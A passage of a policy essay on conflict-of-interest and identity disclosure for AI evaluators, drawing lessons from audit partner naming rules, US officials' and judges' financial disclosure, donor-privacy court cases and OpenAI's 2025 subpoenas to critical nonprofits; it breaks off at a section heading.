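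Patients' reactions to disclosure are a less useful guide for AI evaluation. *Insinuation Anxiety* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2018) reports four experiments in which disclosure made people trust advice less but could also make them feel more pressure to follow it, because refusing might seem to accuse the adviser of dishonesty. A patient facing her surgeon may well feel this pressure, and an official who works with the same evaluators every month might too, but a journalist reading a report on a new model will not.

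Disclosure can also hurt advisers whose work is good. Sah and Feiler (2020) say in *The Disclosure Penalty and the Altruistic Signal* that earlier research, which concentrated on bad advice, overlooked this. CMS tries to limit the problem by explaining that a payment does not imply wrongdoing and by comparing each doctor's payments with those of others in the same specialty. A similar comparison would help readers of an AI register. They may be suspicious of an evaluator who used to work at OpenAI, but less so if the register showed, for example, that a third of the people in the field had also worked for a developer.

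## Naming the auditors of companies

A patient who searches Open Payments already knows her doctor's name, but until 2017 an American company's audit report usually named only the accounting firm, not the person who led the audit. American firms must now name that person, who is called the engagement partner. Britain and the EU also require a name, but allow exceptions when publishing it could put someone in danger.

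A register of AI evaluators would also have to either name individuals or list only their firms, because shares and past jobs often belong to individuals. California's register of AI auditors will not list the people who carry out each audit.

### Why American regulators wanted a name

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of American public companies. Its inspectors had found that audit quality varied between partners at the same firm, so the firm's reputation was an imprecise guide to any one audit. The PCAOB already used partners' histories to help choose which audits to inspect. Company directors knew which partner led their audit, but shareholders generally did not, even though many vote each year on whether to keep the auditor.

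According to the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules on Improving the Transparency of Audits* (2016), the PCAOB expected that naming audit partners could help investors compile a partner's record, including any accounts that a client later had to correct. It also expected that partners might take more care if their names were attached to the audit.

In 2009, on the recommendation of a Treasury advisory committee, the PCAOB asked whether partners should sign audit reports in their own names. Accounting firms objected, and the final rule put the name on a separate form instead. The PCAOB adopted the rule unanimously in December 2015 (Journal of Accountancy, *PCAOB approves audit transparency rule*). Its chairman, Doty (2015), said in *Statement on Adoption of Rules to Require Disclosure of Engagement Partner* that the rule would bring American audits into line with practice abroad.

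### What firms file on Form AP

Rule 3211 requires an accounting firm to file Form AP for each audit report it issues on a public company. The form gives:

- the company's name, the date of the report and the office that issued it
- the engagement partner's full name and a ten-digit Partner ID
- the name and location of any other accounting firm that did at least 5 per cent of the work, measured in hours, and its share
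- the number of firms that did less than 5 per cent each, and their combined share

Firms may give these shares as exact percentages or in bands, such as 10 to 20 per cent. They usually have 35 days to file the form after the audit report first appears in a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB. Anyone can search the forms by partner or by company, and the PCAOB expects to keep them online indefinitely.

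A Partner ID belongs to one person, and the firm may never reassign it. A partner who changes firms gets a new ID, and the new firm must list her old ones. Readers can therefore follow her record even if she changes her name.

Form AP does not cover the partner's shares, past jobs or family. It also omits the engagement quality reviewer, a second auditor who checks the team's main judgements. It is therefore a model only for the part of an AI register that links people to the reports they worked on.

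The PCAOB later tried to tell investors more about the people who conduct each audit, with rules published on govinfo that would have required firms to report figures such as the engagement partner's years of experience. The PCAOB set the project aside after Donald Trump's election, and in 2026 it asked the public whether to revisit the project, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB seeks public input on standard setting priorities for the first time* (2026).

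### Lawsuits, safety and doubts about the benefit

Accounting firms worried most about lawsuits. Under American securities law, an accountant who consents to being named in the documents for a share offering can be liable for errors in the part she certified. Form AP largely avoids this problem because it is not one of those documents. Opinions differed on whether it would make partners easier to sue for fraud under another law, and the PCAOB acknowledged that it could not control how courts would rule.

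The US Chamber of Commerce asked for a rule that would have no effect on liability and would expire after five years unless a review found that it worked. The SEC rejected both requests in its *Order Granting Approval of Proposed Rules* (2016). It accepted that the PCAOB had taken reasonable steps to limit liability, and pointed out that the PCAOB already had a process for reviewing its rules.

Many firms also doubted that naming partners would do much good, because partners already answered to their firms, regulators and the courts, and a large audit is a team effort. The PCAOB replied that one partner still has primary responsibility, and that directors of large companies often interview several candidates for the job. It accepted that investors might learn little from a name alone at first, but expected the names to become more useful as records accumulated.

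Some critics feared that partners would avoid risky clients to protect their records. The PCAOB thought this might be useful if it kept auditors away from likely frauds, but harmful if honest companies with complicated accounts could not get a good audit. AI evaluators could be similarly tempted to avoid the developers that most need examining.

Other commenters asked for an exception for partners who might face violence. The PCAOB refused, arguing that American companies had long named their executives and directors and that there was no indication this had put them in more danger. That argument is reasonable for most companies, but it is weak evidence about the risk at the rare company with violent opponents. Firms also cannot ask the PCAOB to keep a name on Form AP confidential.

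### Huntingdon Life Sciences

Huntingdon Life Sciences was a British laboratory that tested drugs and other substances on animals. The campaign group Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty (SHAC) tried to close it, partly by pressuring the businesses it depended on. The bank HSBC decided to give up a stake of nearly 1 per cent that it held for clients, and Huntingdon's broker left. Huntingdon's auditor, Deloitte & Touche, said at the time that it had no plans to resign and was surprised to be asked, according to Accountancy Age's *Deloittes committed to Huntingdon*.

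The campaigners then turned to Deloitte. Personnel Today, citing reports in The Times, wrote that a secretary who sympathised with the campaign had passed on the details of 135 key staff. The campaigners allegedly printed these details on 70,000 leaflets and planned protests at employees' homes. Deloitte offered its staff specialist security protection.

Deloitte gave up the client after about two weeks of intense protests. BBC News' *Auditors end work for lab firm* (2003) quotes a statement in which Deloitte announced that it had finished the 2002 audit and would not stand for re-election.

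Huntingdon then struggled to replace its auditor. Accountancy Age's *HLS risks delisting in the US* suggested that the other large firms did not want to expose their staff to intimidation. Accountancy Age's *Huntingdon seeks audit rescue* (2003) reported that Huntingdon considered asking the government either to audit the company or to let it keep a new auditor's identity secret. But its parent company's shares traded in the United States, where the annual report had to include an auditor's report. Accountancy Age's *Huntingdon to protect its auditor* reported that SHAC promised to target any successor, even after the audit was over.

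Other companies had reason to take such threats seriously. SHAC listed the American company Chiron as a target in May 2003, and two bombs exploded at its premises that August, injuring nobody, BioWorld reported. The Independent described letters sent to the homes of directors at 17 companies, mostly small building contractors, threatening their families unless they stopped working with Huntingdon.

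The case gives only qualified support for secrecy, because the campaigners reportedly got the 135 names from a leak rather than a published audit report. Hiding the lead partner's name would not have protected the other staff, because the campaigners already knew which firm to target.

### When British and EU law allow a name to be withheld

The Companies Act 2006 gave British companies an exemption much like the one Huntingdon had wanted. Published audit reports must normally name the auditor and, if the auditor is a firm, the individual who signed, called the senior statutory auditor. Section 506, in *Part 16 Audit* (2024), lets a company omit both names from published copies and the copy it files with the companies registrar.

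To withhold the names, the company needs reasonable grounds for thinking that publishing them would create, or be likely to create, a serious risk of violence or intimidation. The risk can be to the auditor, the individual who signed the report or anyone else, such as the auditor's family. The company must then pass a resolution and notify the Secretary of State, a government minister, of the names and the report's financial year. Published copies must state that it has taken both steps, according to the text on Better Regulation, so readers can tell that the names are missing and roughly why.

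The company has to notify the minister but does not need permission. It can therefore act quickly in an emergency, but nobody outside the company has to agree beforehand that the danger is serious.

According to Better Regulation, similar rules apply to friendly societies, which are mutual organisations owned by their members. They also apply to syndicates at the Lloyd's insurance market, under Better Regulation's *Regulation 14 Circumstances in which names may be omitted*.

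Article 28 of the EU's 2006 audit directive requires the individual auditor to sign the report. In exceptional circumstances, member states may allow the signature to be kept from the public if disclosing it could lead to an "imminent and significant threat to the personal security of any person", but the authorities must still know the auditor's name.

| Audits covered | Who decides to withhold the name | Danger required | Who still receives the name |
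|---|---|---|---|
| British companies | The company | Serious risk of violence or intimidation | Secretary of State |
| British friendly societies | Members, at a general meeting | Same | Financial regulators |
| Lloyd's syndicates | The syndicate's managing agent | Same | The regulator |
| EU companies | Depends on national law | Imminent and significant threat to someone's security | The competent authorities |
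| American public companies | Nobody | No exemption | The public |

The EU's test is stricter than the British one because it requires an imminent threat. Deloitte's staff would probably have met either test in February 2003. It might have been harder to show an imminent threat to a new auditor whom the campaigners had not yet identified, although SHAC had promised to pursue whoever took the job.

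### Whether naming partners improves audits

Outsiders cannot directly see how good an audit was, so researchers look for signs of poor auditing in the company's accounts. One common sign is abnormal accruals, unusually large gaps between a company's reported profit and its cash flow. These can mean that managers manipulated the profit and the auditor let them.

Carcello and Li (2013) compared British audits before and after partners had to sign in their own names. Abnormal accruals fell, fewer companies narrowly met an earnings target, and auditors qualified their opinions more often. Audit fees rose from $475,900 to $477,000. But Britain introduced other audit and reporting rules at about the same time, and the study period included the financial crisis, so the signatures may not have caused the improvement. A Dutch study by Blay and colleagues (2014) found no significant change in the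 quality of reported earnings. They speculated that Dutch auditors were already careful.

The first American results conflicted. Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash (2019), in *Audit partner identification and characteristics*, found better audits, higher fees and shorter delays in the first year of Form AP. Cunningham, Li and colleagues (2019), in *What's in a Name?*, compared the same companies before and after the rule and also found higher scores on several measures of quality. They then checked whether companies unaffected by the rule had improved too.

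Cunningham and colleagues compared the newly affected companies with companies that had already identified their partner at a shareholder meeting, and with companies whose auditors had signed just before the rule took effect. If naming partners had caused the improvement, the newly affected companies should have improved more than both groups. The study found no significant difference on eight of nine measures of quality. On the ninth, the newly affected companies recognised bad news in their accounts sooner. Their fees rose by about 4 per cent more than in the first comparison group, but not significantly more than in the second.

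This is stronger evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison, though it covers only the first few months of the rule. It also does not rule out a modest improvement in quality.

Li worked on both studies, so a different choice of researchers does not fully explain the gap between the results. Differences between the British and American rules could explain some of it. A British partner signs the report herself, while an American firm can name the partner on a separate form weeks later. Signing may make a partner feel more responsible. American partners also faced more lawsuits and closer supervision than partners in many other countries before the rule, so naming them may have added little pressure.

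#### Later studies

Extra caution can also produce false alarms. Auditors sometimes warn that a company may not survive the coming year. *U.S. Audit partner identification and auditor reporting* (2022) found that auditors gave more of these warnings after Form AP began, including more false alarms. An AI evaluator worried about her reputation might likewise exaggerate a danger to avoid missing one.

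Investors may still find the names useful even if audits have not improved. Aobdia, Castellani and Richardson describe a test of this in *Do Investors Care Who Led the Audit?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024). When a company had to correct its accounts, the share prices of its audit partner's other clients performed 0.86 percentage points worse than those of other companies affected by the news. The effect was larger when the correction was more serious. An earlier study had found no significant market reaction when the PCAOB released the forms themselves. The names seem to have become useful once investors could connect them to something else they knew. A note below the post discloses that Aobdia advises the PCAOB.

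A fall in share prices does not prove that the partner's other audits were bad. Firms may give difficult clients to their best partners, whose records then look worse than those of partners with easy clients. The same could happen to an AI evaluator who takes on the hardest investigations.

Withholding names can also cast suspicion on innocent people. The accounting firm KPMG used confidential information about which of its audits the PCAOB planned to inspect, and withheld the names of the partners involved. *Is Audit Partner Identification Useful?* (2023) explains that investors could not tell whether a company's audit partner had left because of the scandal or because of routine rotation. Similarly, if a register of AI evaluators reported that one unnamed member of a team of six had broken the rules, the other five would come under suspicion.

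### What an AI register could copy

#### A name that only the registrar knows

The British and EU exemptions hide a name from the public but not from the authorities. An AI registrar could do the same for an evaluator in danger. It would keep her name and full declaration, while the public entry might read "name withheld for safety; former OpenAI employee; wrote the conclusions". Readers would lose much less information than if the register hid her past job, and the registrar could still check whether she should have recused herself.

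A number like the American Partner ID would let readers follow an unnamed evaluator from one report to the next. Unlike the Partner ID, it should not include a code for the evaluator's employer. Even then, a few reports with the same number might identify someone in such a small field, so the registrar may sometimes have to omit the number or describe a tie more generally.

The leak at Deloitte suggests that the confidential list could leak too. Only a few people should have access to it, and it should contain no home addresses unless the registrar needs them.

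#### An exemption that needs a reason

Neither exemption covers auditors who simply prefer to be anonymous. Evaluators who want anonymity in an AI register should also have to give specific reasons, such as threats they have received or an attack on someone doing similar work. They should not have to wait until someone threatens them personally. A likely risk should suffice, as it does under section 506. Fear of embarrassment or online criticism would not be enough. If evaluators could refuse to be named without giving a reason, the register would have the same gaps as Disclosure UK.

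In Britain, the audited company decides whether to withhold its auditor's name, an arrangement that would suit AI evaluation badly. A developer with that power could hide the name of a friendly evaluator or expose a critic. Instead, the evaluator should apply to have the name withheld and the registrar should decide, much as American judges who face threats can ask for parts of their financial reports to be redacted. The registrar should keep the name off the register until it has decided, because it cannot take back a name that people have already copied.

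The British notice covers one financial year, which suggests a sensible time limit for an evaluator's exemption. She could renew it with a short update on the threat, and the registrar could restore her name when the danger had passed. The registrar should first check whether her name would also identify colleagues who still need protection.

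## Financial disclosure by American officials and judges

American audit partners must publicly disclose their names but not their shareholdings. Senior US government officials have had to disclose both since the Ethics in Government Act of 1978. Less senior staff whose work could affect outside businesses file a confidential report instead. In 2012 Congress ordered the public reports of about 28,000 officials to be put online, but a year later it dropped the plan for most of them. Congress moved towards more disclosure for judges, even after a gunman had attacked a judge's family.

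### The public report and the confidential report

Executive branch officials file the public report, Form 278e, if their jobs rank above GS-15, the top grade of the main civil service pay scale, or carry equivalent pay. According to the Office of Government Ethics' *OGE Form 278e*, filers list their outside positions, assets and income from past jobs, agreements with employers, and anyone who paid them more than $5,000 in a year. They also list their spouse's job-related assets and income, as well as other investments, trades, debts and gifts for themselves, their spouse and their dependent children.

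An official files a financial disclosure report within 30 days of starting the job, by 15 May each year, and within 30 days of leaving. The fee for filing more than 30 days late is $200.

Less senior staff file Form 450 if their agency concludes that they use significant judgement, without close supervision, in certain kinds of work. Under the rule, reproduced on FindLaw, this work includes awarding contracts, managing grants, regulating or auditing organisations outside the federal government, and making other decisions with a direct and substantial economic effect on such organisations. Outside experts and advisory committee members may also have to file.

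| | Form 278e | Form 450 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of assets | In bands | Not required |
| Bank savings | Above $5,000 at one institution | Not required |
| Who reviews it | Agency ethics officials | Agency ethics officials, sometimes the filer's supervisor |
| Public access | On request, or online for the highest offices | None, apart from a federal court order or rights under the Privacy Act |

Agencies normally destroy the confidential reports after six years, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Custody of and denial of public access to confidential reports* (2023).

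Form 450 can leave out amounts because an ethics official mainly needs to know which companies to keep the filer away from, and can ask the filer for more detail. Someone reading a published AI evaluation cannot ask the evaluator, so a register needs to include at least a rough value for any shares the evaluator has kept.

Neither form is meant to show how rich someone is. Even on the public form, officials leave out their homes, loans from close relatives and federal pensions.

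### Value bands in practice

Officials filing Form 278e report any investment worth more than $1,000 and choose a band for its value. The first bands listed in the eCFR are $1,001 to $15,000, $15,001 to $50,000, $50,001 to $100,000 and $100,001 to $250,000, and the top band is more than $50 million. The value of 500 Anthropic shares crossed the $50,000 boundary on the company's first day of trading.

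The bands conceal large differences at both ends of the scale. A holding in the lowest band could be 15 times as large as another in the same band. For property that belongs only to a spouse or dependent child, the scale stops at "greater than $1,000,000". If an official's husband owned $40 million of Anthropic shares in his own name, readers could not distinguish them from a holding of $1.1 million. The shorter scale protects his privacy and seems reasonable for a house he rents out, but an AI register should use the full scale for shares in a company that his wife evaluates.

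Shares in a private company are harder to place in a value band because they have no market price. Filers may give a recent appraisal, the purchase price and date, or a statement that the value is "not readily ascertainable". A former OpenAI employee who used a purchase price from 2021 could report a value several bands too low. An AI register could avoid this by requiring filers to use the price from the developer's latest share sale.

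Officials normally have to list each asset in a retirement or brokerage account separately, with an exception for certain investment funds. The Congressional Research Service's *The STOCK Act, Insider Trading, and Public Financial Reporting by Federal Officials* explains that, for reports of trades, the exception covers widely held, diversified funds whose investments the official cannot control. The same exception would keep an evaluator's index fund out of an AI register even if the fund held a small stake in every publicly traded AI developer.

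### The plan to put 28,000 reports online

The STOCK Act (Stop Trading on Congressional Knowledge Act) followed a 2011 television report about insider trading in Congress. President Obama signed the law in April 2012. It confirmed that members of Congress and federal officials may not trade on confidential information from their work. Officials who file public reports must disclose most securities trades above $1,000 within 45 days.

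Two other provisions would be useful for AI evaluators. Officials who file public reports must tell their ethics office within three days if they start negotiating for a private job, and recuse themselves where there is a conflict. They also may not buy shares in a company's initial public offering on terms unavailable to ordinary investors. For instance, Anthropic could not have reserved cheap shares for a senior government evaluator before its listing.

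The original bill was aimed at Congress. The Senate added the executive branch through an amendment that had received no hearing. The Senate's version would have put about 300,000 reports online, including confidential ones. The House limited the requirement to public reports, which reduced the number to about 28,000. People could already request these reports from each official's agency, but the new law would have let anyone search, sort and download them all.

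Federal employees sued, and in March 2013 a court in Maryland indicated that forced publication online might violate their constitutional right to privacy. Congress had meanwhile postponed the posting and commissioned the National Academy of Public Administration, a nonprofit that advises the government, to study the risks.

#### What the National Academy found

*The STOCK Act* (Chu, Lachance and colleagues, 2013) draws on interviews with more than 150 people from 59 organisations. It concludes that posting officials' financial disclosures online would create unwarranted risks to national security, law enforcement and officials' privacy, and would do little to reveal conflicts of interest.

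The panel was more worried about how easily someone could combine thousands of forms with other personal information online than about any single form. An identity thief would get verified details of people's assets. A foreign intelligence service could look for officials with heavy debts and offer them money, and kidnappers could pick out wealthy diplomats. The Defense Department estimated that 30 per cent of its public filers worked in intelligence.

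But the panel had almost no data on actual harm. House members' reports had been online since 2008 and those of some political appointees since 2009, yet nobody had systematically recorded whether this harmed them. Such harm is hard to study because victims of identity theft seldom know where the thief got their details. Many of the people interviewed also worked for agencies whose senior staff would have had their finances posted online.

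Ethics officials argued that a list of shares reveals little about conflicts of interest to someone who doesn't know what the official works on. An agency's reviewers know both the shares and the work, and at least two of them check each report. The ethics officials also feared many mistaken accusations based on job titles. Linking each tie to the evaluations it affects, as the EFSA case suggested, would answer much of these objections. The ethics officials were also partly defending their own work, which Congress's audit agency was supposed to review periodically but had not reviewed since the early 1990s.

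Agencies also expected to lose staff. The National Institutes of Health, NASA and the National Science Foundation were among those most likely to report that candidates had turned down jobs because of the posting rule. They gave examples but few figures. AI evaluation could have the same difficulty, because a developer's former employees are often both the best qualified candidates and the ones with the most to declare.

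#### The repeal and its critics

The Academy's panel recommended suspending the posting requirement and reviewing the whole ethics system. Within weeks, Congress repealed the requirement for most officials. The Senate took up the bill on 11 April 2013, the day it was introduced, and the House passed it the next day in 30 seconds without debate, according to WFAE's *How Congress Quietly Overhauled Its Insider-Trading Law* (2013). Obama signed it on 15 April.

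The president, vice-president, members of Congress, candidates for those offices and the highest appointed officials still have their reports posted online. According to Public Citizen's *STOCK Act prohibits insider trading in Congress*, about 70 executive branch officials remain under the rule.

Public Radio Tulsa (2013) reported that the Sunlight Foundation, which campaigned for open government, called the repeal an "epic failure". Craig Holman, a lobbyist for the consumer group Public Citizen, accepted that covering 28,000 people may have gone too far. In *Shame on Congress for repealing major provision of STOCK Act*, he argued that Congress should have suspended the rule for less senior officials while it decided whom to exempt. He particularly objected to exempting congressional staff, who, unlike most executive branch officials, had no conflict of interest restrictions on their investments.

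Security experts were divided too. CJR's *STOCK fraud?* (2013) consulted four who had no part in the study, and all of them rejected the security argument. One said that anyone could already buy similar information from a credit service for $40. He accepted that some sensitive jobs might deserve an exemption but thought these were few and easy to identify. The cybersecurity experts interviewed for the Academy had responded to a similar argument by saying that the forms contain important details, including about relatives, that internet searches don't usually reveal.

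Neither side had measured the danger, but Holman's proposal seems better than what Congress did, because the risk to an undercover officer is a poor reason to hide the shares of an official who awards grants in Washington.

The public can still request the reports that Congress took off the internet. To read a congressional aide's report in 2013, a visitor had to go to an office basement in Washington, register, search for the aide by name and pay 10 cents a page. With some 2,900 aides on file, looking for patterns was nearly impossible. The same system would protect AI evaluators much less, because they are so few that one person could request every report in an afternoon.

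### Judges' shares and judges' safety

An American federal judge must stand aside from a case if she owns even one share in a company involved. Judges have to use software that checks for such conflicts, but it can only find those involving companies they have entered.

In September 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported that 131 federal judges had heard 685 cases since 2010 involving companies in which they or their families held shares. Its reporters had compared the judges' disclosure forms with court records, and their findings show that outsiders can find conflicts that internal checks miss, at least when those checks are limited. The judiciary's reviewers mainly looked at whether reports were complete and consistent, as Chu and colleagues had noted eight years earlier. The Journal's count does not show that the shares changed any ruling.

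Congress responded in May 2022 with the Courthouse Ethics and Transparency Act, which required a searchable online database of judges' reports. The courts must post each report within 90 days of receiving it, and judges must now disclose trades on the same 45-day schedule as other officials. A report that a judge files in mid-May may not appear until mid-August, when its list of investments is more than seven months old. AI evaluations often last only weeks, so an annual report would be too slow. Evaluators should update their declarations before each project.

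The database law came less than two years after a lawyer, disguised as a delivery driver, went to the New Jersey home of a federal judge who had handled one of his cases. He killed her 20-year-old son, Daniel Anderl, and wounded her husband. The judge said the lawyer had compiled a dossier on her family that included their address. In December 2022 Congress passed a law named after her son that lets judges have their home addresses and similar details removed from the internet and restricts how data brokers can sell this information.

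The two laws are easy to reconcile because someone checking a judge's impartiality needs to know which companies she owns shares in but doesn't need to know where she lives.

#### How redactions work

Financial information can sometimes help an attacker. If a judge's report lists a small family business, for example, a stranger could learn where her husband works. Judges and court employees who file reports can therefore ask for parts to be redacted.

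A committee of judges decides on these requests after consulting the US Marshals Service, which protects the courts and can ask local police about a threat. The committee must find that the information could endanger the filer or a family member. It may remove only what is necessary, and only for as long as the threat lasts. Approvals last a year and are renewable. The committee also reports annually to both houses of Congress on how it has used this power. The system covered between 4,200 and 4,500 filers in 2013, about half of them judges.

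An AI registrar would have no marshals to consult, so it would need an arrangement with the police or an independent security adviser. Otherwise it would have to judge threats itself, and would probably approve too many requests out of caution or too few out of ignorance. As with objections to being named, it should publish how many requests it approves each year.

Redaction can also hide a conflict of interest. If the committee removed a company's name from a judge's report, people suing that company could not tell that she owned its shares, and would have to rely on her to recuse herself. An AI registrar that held the full declaration could check for such conflicts itself.

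### Which rules cover government AI evaluators

The American testing centre, renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026, is part of the Commerce Department, so the executive branch rules apply to its staff. Its most senior officials file Form 278e, and the public can request copies of their filings.

A tester one grade lower who used to work at OpenAI and still owns its shares would file Form 450 if the department concluded that her duties qualify. Testing a developer's model could count as auditing an outside organisation, or as work with a substantial economic effect on one. But CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements, and the department might decide that her supervisor makes the important judgements, in which case she might file neither form. The public would not see her shareholdings either way, because Form 450 is confidential.

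Criminal law still requires executive branch employees to recuse themselves from any matter that affects a company they are negotiating with for a job. As with California's rule on job talks, the public probably would not learn whether a CAISI tester had recused themselves.

A temporary government expert who is expected to serve no more than 60 days in a year does not file a public financial report on joining. For an expert who will serve longer, but fewer than 130 days, the Office of Government Ethics can waive public disclosure if the government has a special need for her services and a conflict of interest is unlikely. Her full report then stays confidential, but the letter requesting the waiver is public, so readers can learn that she is serving and that someone has read her report. The FDA's published waivers are similar but reveal more about the interest itself.

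Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its staff are generally civil servants, who must declare to their department any shares or business interests, their own or a close relative's, that their official position could benefit. Departments publish some information about senior civil servants' paid outside work, but an ordinary tester's shares stay confidential.

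| Evaluator | Declaration | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| Senior CAISSI official | Form 278e | The report, on request |
| Less senior CAISSI tester | Form 450, if her duties qualify | Nothing |
| Temporary American expert with a waiver | Full report, kept confidential | The letter requesting the waiver |
| Tester at the British institute | Relevant interests, to the department | Usually nothing |

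Government testers are overseen by an ethics office and can be prosecuted for a conflict of interest, while most private evaluators are subject only to their employer's policy. That difference may justify requiring more disclosure from private evaluators than governments require from their own testers, though private evaluators could reasonably object.

### Political pressure at the American centre

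Financial disclosure forms would not reveal the political pressure that has most worried CAISI's critics in 2026. In April the White House asked the centre's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign days after he started. Some officials attributed this to the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. New senior officials have 30 days to file their first public report, so he may have left before his was due.

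In June, administration officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while they carried out a new executive order. They had also made it remove an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. The announcement was a public record of the centre's ties to developers, and rules on officials' personal finances would not have required it to stay online.

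*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (Associated Press, 2026) found in November that the centre still lacked a permanent director and was not publishing its research. Two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

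There are respectable reasons for closer control. An assessment of a model's hacking abilities could help attackers. According to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a White House official told The Information that coordination with the Commerce Department had been poor. Some people also hope the move will bring the centre more attention and money. Its annual budget is $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

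The former officials' account does not show that anyone has changed a finding, but the centre has stopped publishing, so outsiders have no findings to compare with those of other evaluators. An entry for a government evaluator should therefore state who supervises it, who can stop it from publishing, and whether anyone did so during the year. An entry for a private evaluator should include the last two items as well, since a developer's lawyers can have the same power.

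## Donor lists and the fear of reprisals

Most of the best-known private evaluators are nonprofits that rely on donations, so a register showing who funds them would have to name at least some donors. American law limits a government's power to demand donors' names, because people who support an unpopular group may lose their jobs or receive threats if others find out.

Under the Supreme Court's rulings, a law that made every evaluator list all its donors would probably fail. A law limited to donors with a stake in an AI developer would have a better chance. Private organisations can ask for more disclosure than a government can.

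### A membership list in Alabama

In 1956 Alabama's attorney general sued to expel the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) from the state. His formal complaint was that it had never registered as an out-of-state corporation. The Free Speech Center, which publishes an encyclopedia of First Amendment law, describes the state's investigation of the NAACP as a response to the 1954 ruling against racial segregation in schools. A state court ordered the NAACP to hand over its records, including the names and addresses of all its members in Alabama. The NAACP offered to register and produced nearly everything else, but it refused to name its ordinary members, and the court fined it $100,000.

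In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously overturned a fine imposed on the NAACP for refusing to give the state its membership lists. The NAACP had shown that members whose names became public had lost jobs and faced threats of violence, and Alabama did not dispute this. The Court reasoned that fear of exposure would make people leave the group or never join, so freedom to associate depends partly on privacy. Alabama argued that any harm would come from private citizens, but the Court answered that those citizens could act only after the state had forced the names to be disclosed. Alabama also could not explain how the names would help it decide whether the NAACP should have registered.

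The NAACP did not object to naming its officers and employees, and it told the state how many members it had and how much they paid in dues. The Court saw no constitutional problem with these disclosures on the facts of the case. A register of AI evaluators could include similar information, such as the names of board members, the number of donors and the total they gave.

### California's demand for charities' donors

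Until 2021 California required charities that raised money there to send the attorney general Schedule B, the part of their federal tax return that lists major donors, generally those who gave more than $5,000 in a year. The state promised to keep the lists confidential. About 60,000 charities renewed their registration each year, and nearly all had to file a Schedule B.

Two conservative nonprofits, the Americans for Prosperity Foundation and the Thomas More Law Center, had registered with California since 2001 without naming their donors. They sued after the state threatened to suspend their registrations and fine their officers. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down California's requirement that charities report their major donors to the state. The ruling applied to all charities, not just the two that sued, and three justices dissented.

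The Court applied a test called exacting scrutiny, which a disclosure rule must pass in three respects:

1. The government has an important interest, strong enough to justify the burden on people's freedom to associate.
2. The disclosure has a substantial relation to that interest.
3. The rule is narrowly tailored, meaning that it demands no more than is in proportion to the interest. It need not be the least intrusive rule possible, but the government must show why less intrusive ones would not do.

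California had an important interest in catching dishonest charities, but its rule was far too broad. The trial court had not found "a single, concrete instance" in which collecting the lists before an investigation had helped the state. Officials could instead ask a suspected charity for its list by letter or subpoena, but they had not considered relying on those methods. The Court concluded that California mostly wanted the lists for convenience.

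#### Threats and leaks

A contractor at the Foundation's headquarters had written online that he could easily walk into the chief executive's office and slit his throat. The Law Center had received threats, harassing calls and obscene emails. The nonprofits also described bomb threats, stalking and physical violence against themselves and their supporters.

The state's promise of confidentiality was also unreliable. During the lawsuit, the Foundation found nearly 2,000 confidential Schedule Bs on the attorney general's website, including dozens the day before the trial. One of its expert witnesses discovered that he could open hundreds of thousands of confidential documents by changing one digit in a web address. California then improved its security, but the trial court thought donors still had good reason to worry. Donors would have to trust a similar promise from an AI registrar that kept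 their names confidential, and the registrar would probably have a much smaller staff.

#### The dissent

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by two colleagues, accepted that these two groups' donors would face reprisals if the public learned their names. But she saw no evidence that a confidential filing would harm them, or that donors to most charities, such as a children's baseball league or a horticultural society, had anything to fear. In her view, the majority had abandoned the Court's usual requirement that challengers prove a real risk of harm. She would have upheld the rule, though she wrote that she would have had some sympathy for a narrower decision exempting only these two groups.

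She also disputed the claim that the lists were useless. One official had testified to using them "all the time", and others had seen charities destroy or fabricate records after learning of an investigation. She cited research that most donors like publicity, including a study in which anonymous gifts made up less than 1 per cent of donations to two law schools and a university. Such research is a poor guide to how an engineer would feel about publicly funding a group that criticises her employer.

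#### A demand that nobody has enforced

The Court extended its protection of donors in April 2026. New Jersey's attorney general had subpoenaed First Choice, a chain of anti-abortion pregnancy centres, for most of its donors' names, addresses, phone numbers and places of work. The Iowa Legislative Services Agency's *United States Supreme Court Decision* explains that lower courts found First Choice had suffered no harm because no court had yet enforced the subpoena. The justices unanimously disagreed, ruling that the threat of enforcement was enough to let First Choice sue. Several donors had said they would have been less likely to give if they had expected the government to learn who they were.

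An offer to keep the names confidential did not change the result. According to Mother Jones' *Supreme Court Just Made It Harder to Investigate Anti-Abortion Crisis Pregnancy Centers* (2026), Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that such demands can deter donors even when only officials will see the names. The ruling decided only whether First Choice could sue, not whether the subpoena was lawful. Still, it suggests that having evaluators name their donors only to a government registrar may not avoid the problem.

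### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

A developer can also use the courts to look for donors. Elon Musk, who had helped launch OpenAI and later founded a rival, sued it over its plans to operate as a for-profit business. In 2025, as part of that case, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025).

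*OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that OpenAI served two subpoenas in early August, one addressed to Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation, and one to the group's general counsel personally. OpenAI asked about Encode's funders and any communications with Musk. In a post quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #15*, the general counsel wrote that OpenAI also wanted all his private communications about SB 53, a California bill on transparency and whistleblower protection at large AI companies. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, OpenAI sent a nearly identical subpoena to the Midas Project, a watchdog with one employee, and demanded its communications with journalists and lawmakers.

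#### OpenAI's reasons

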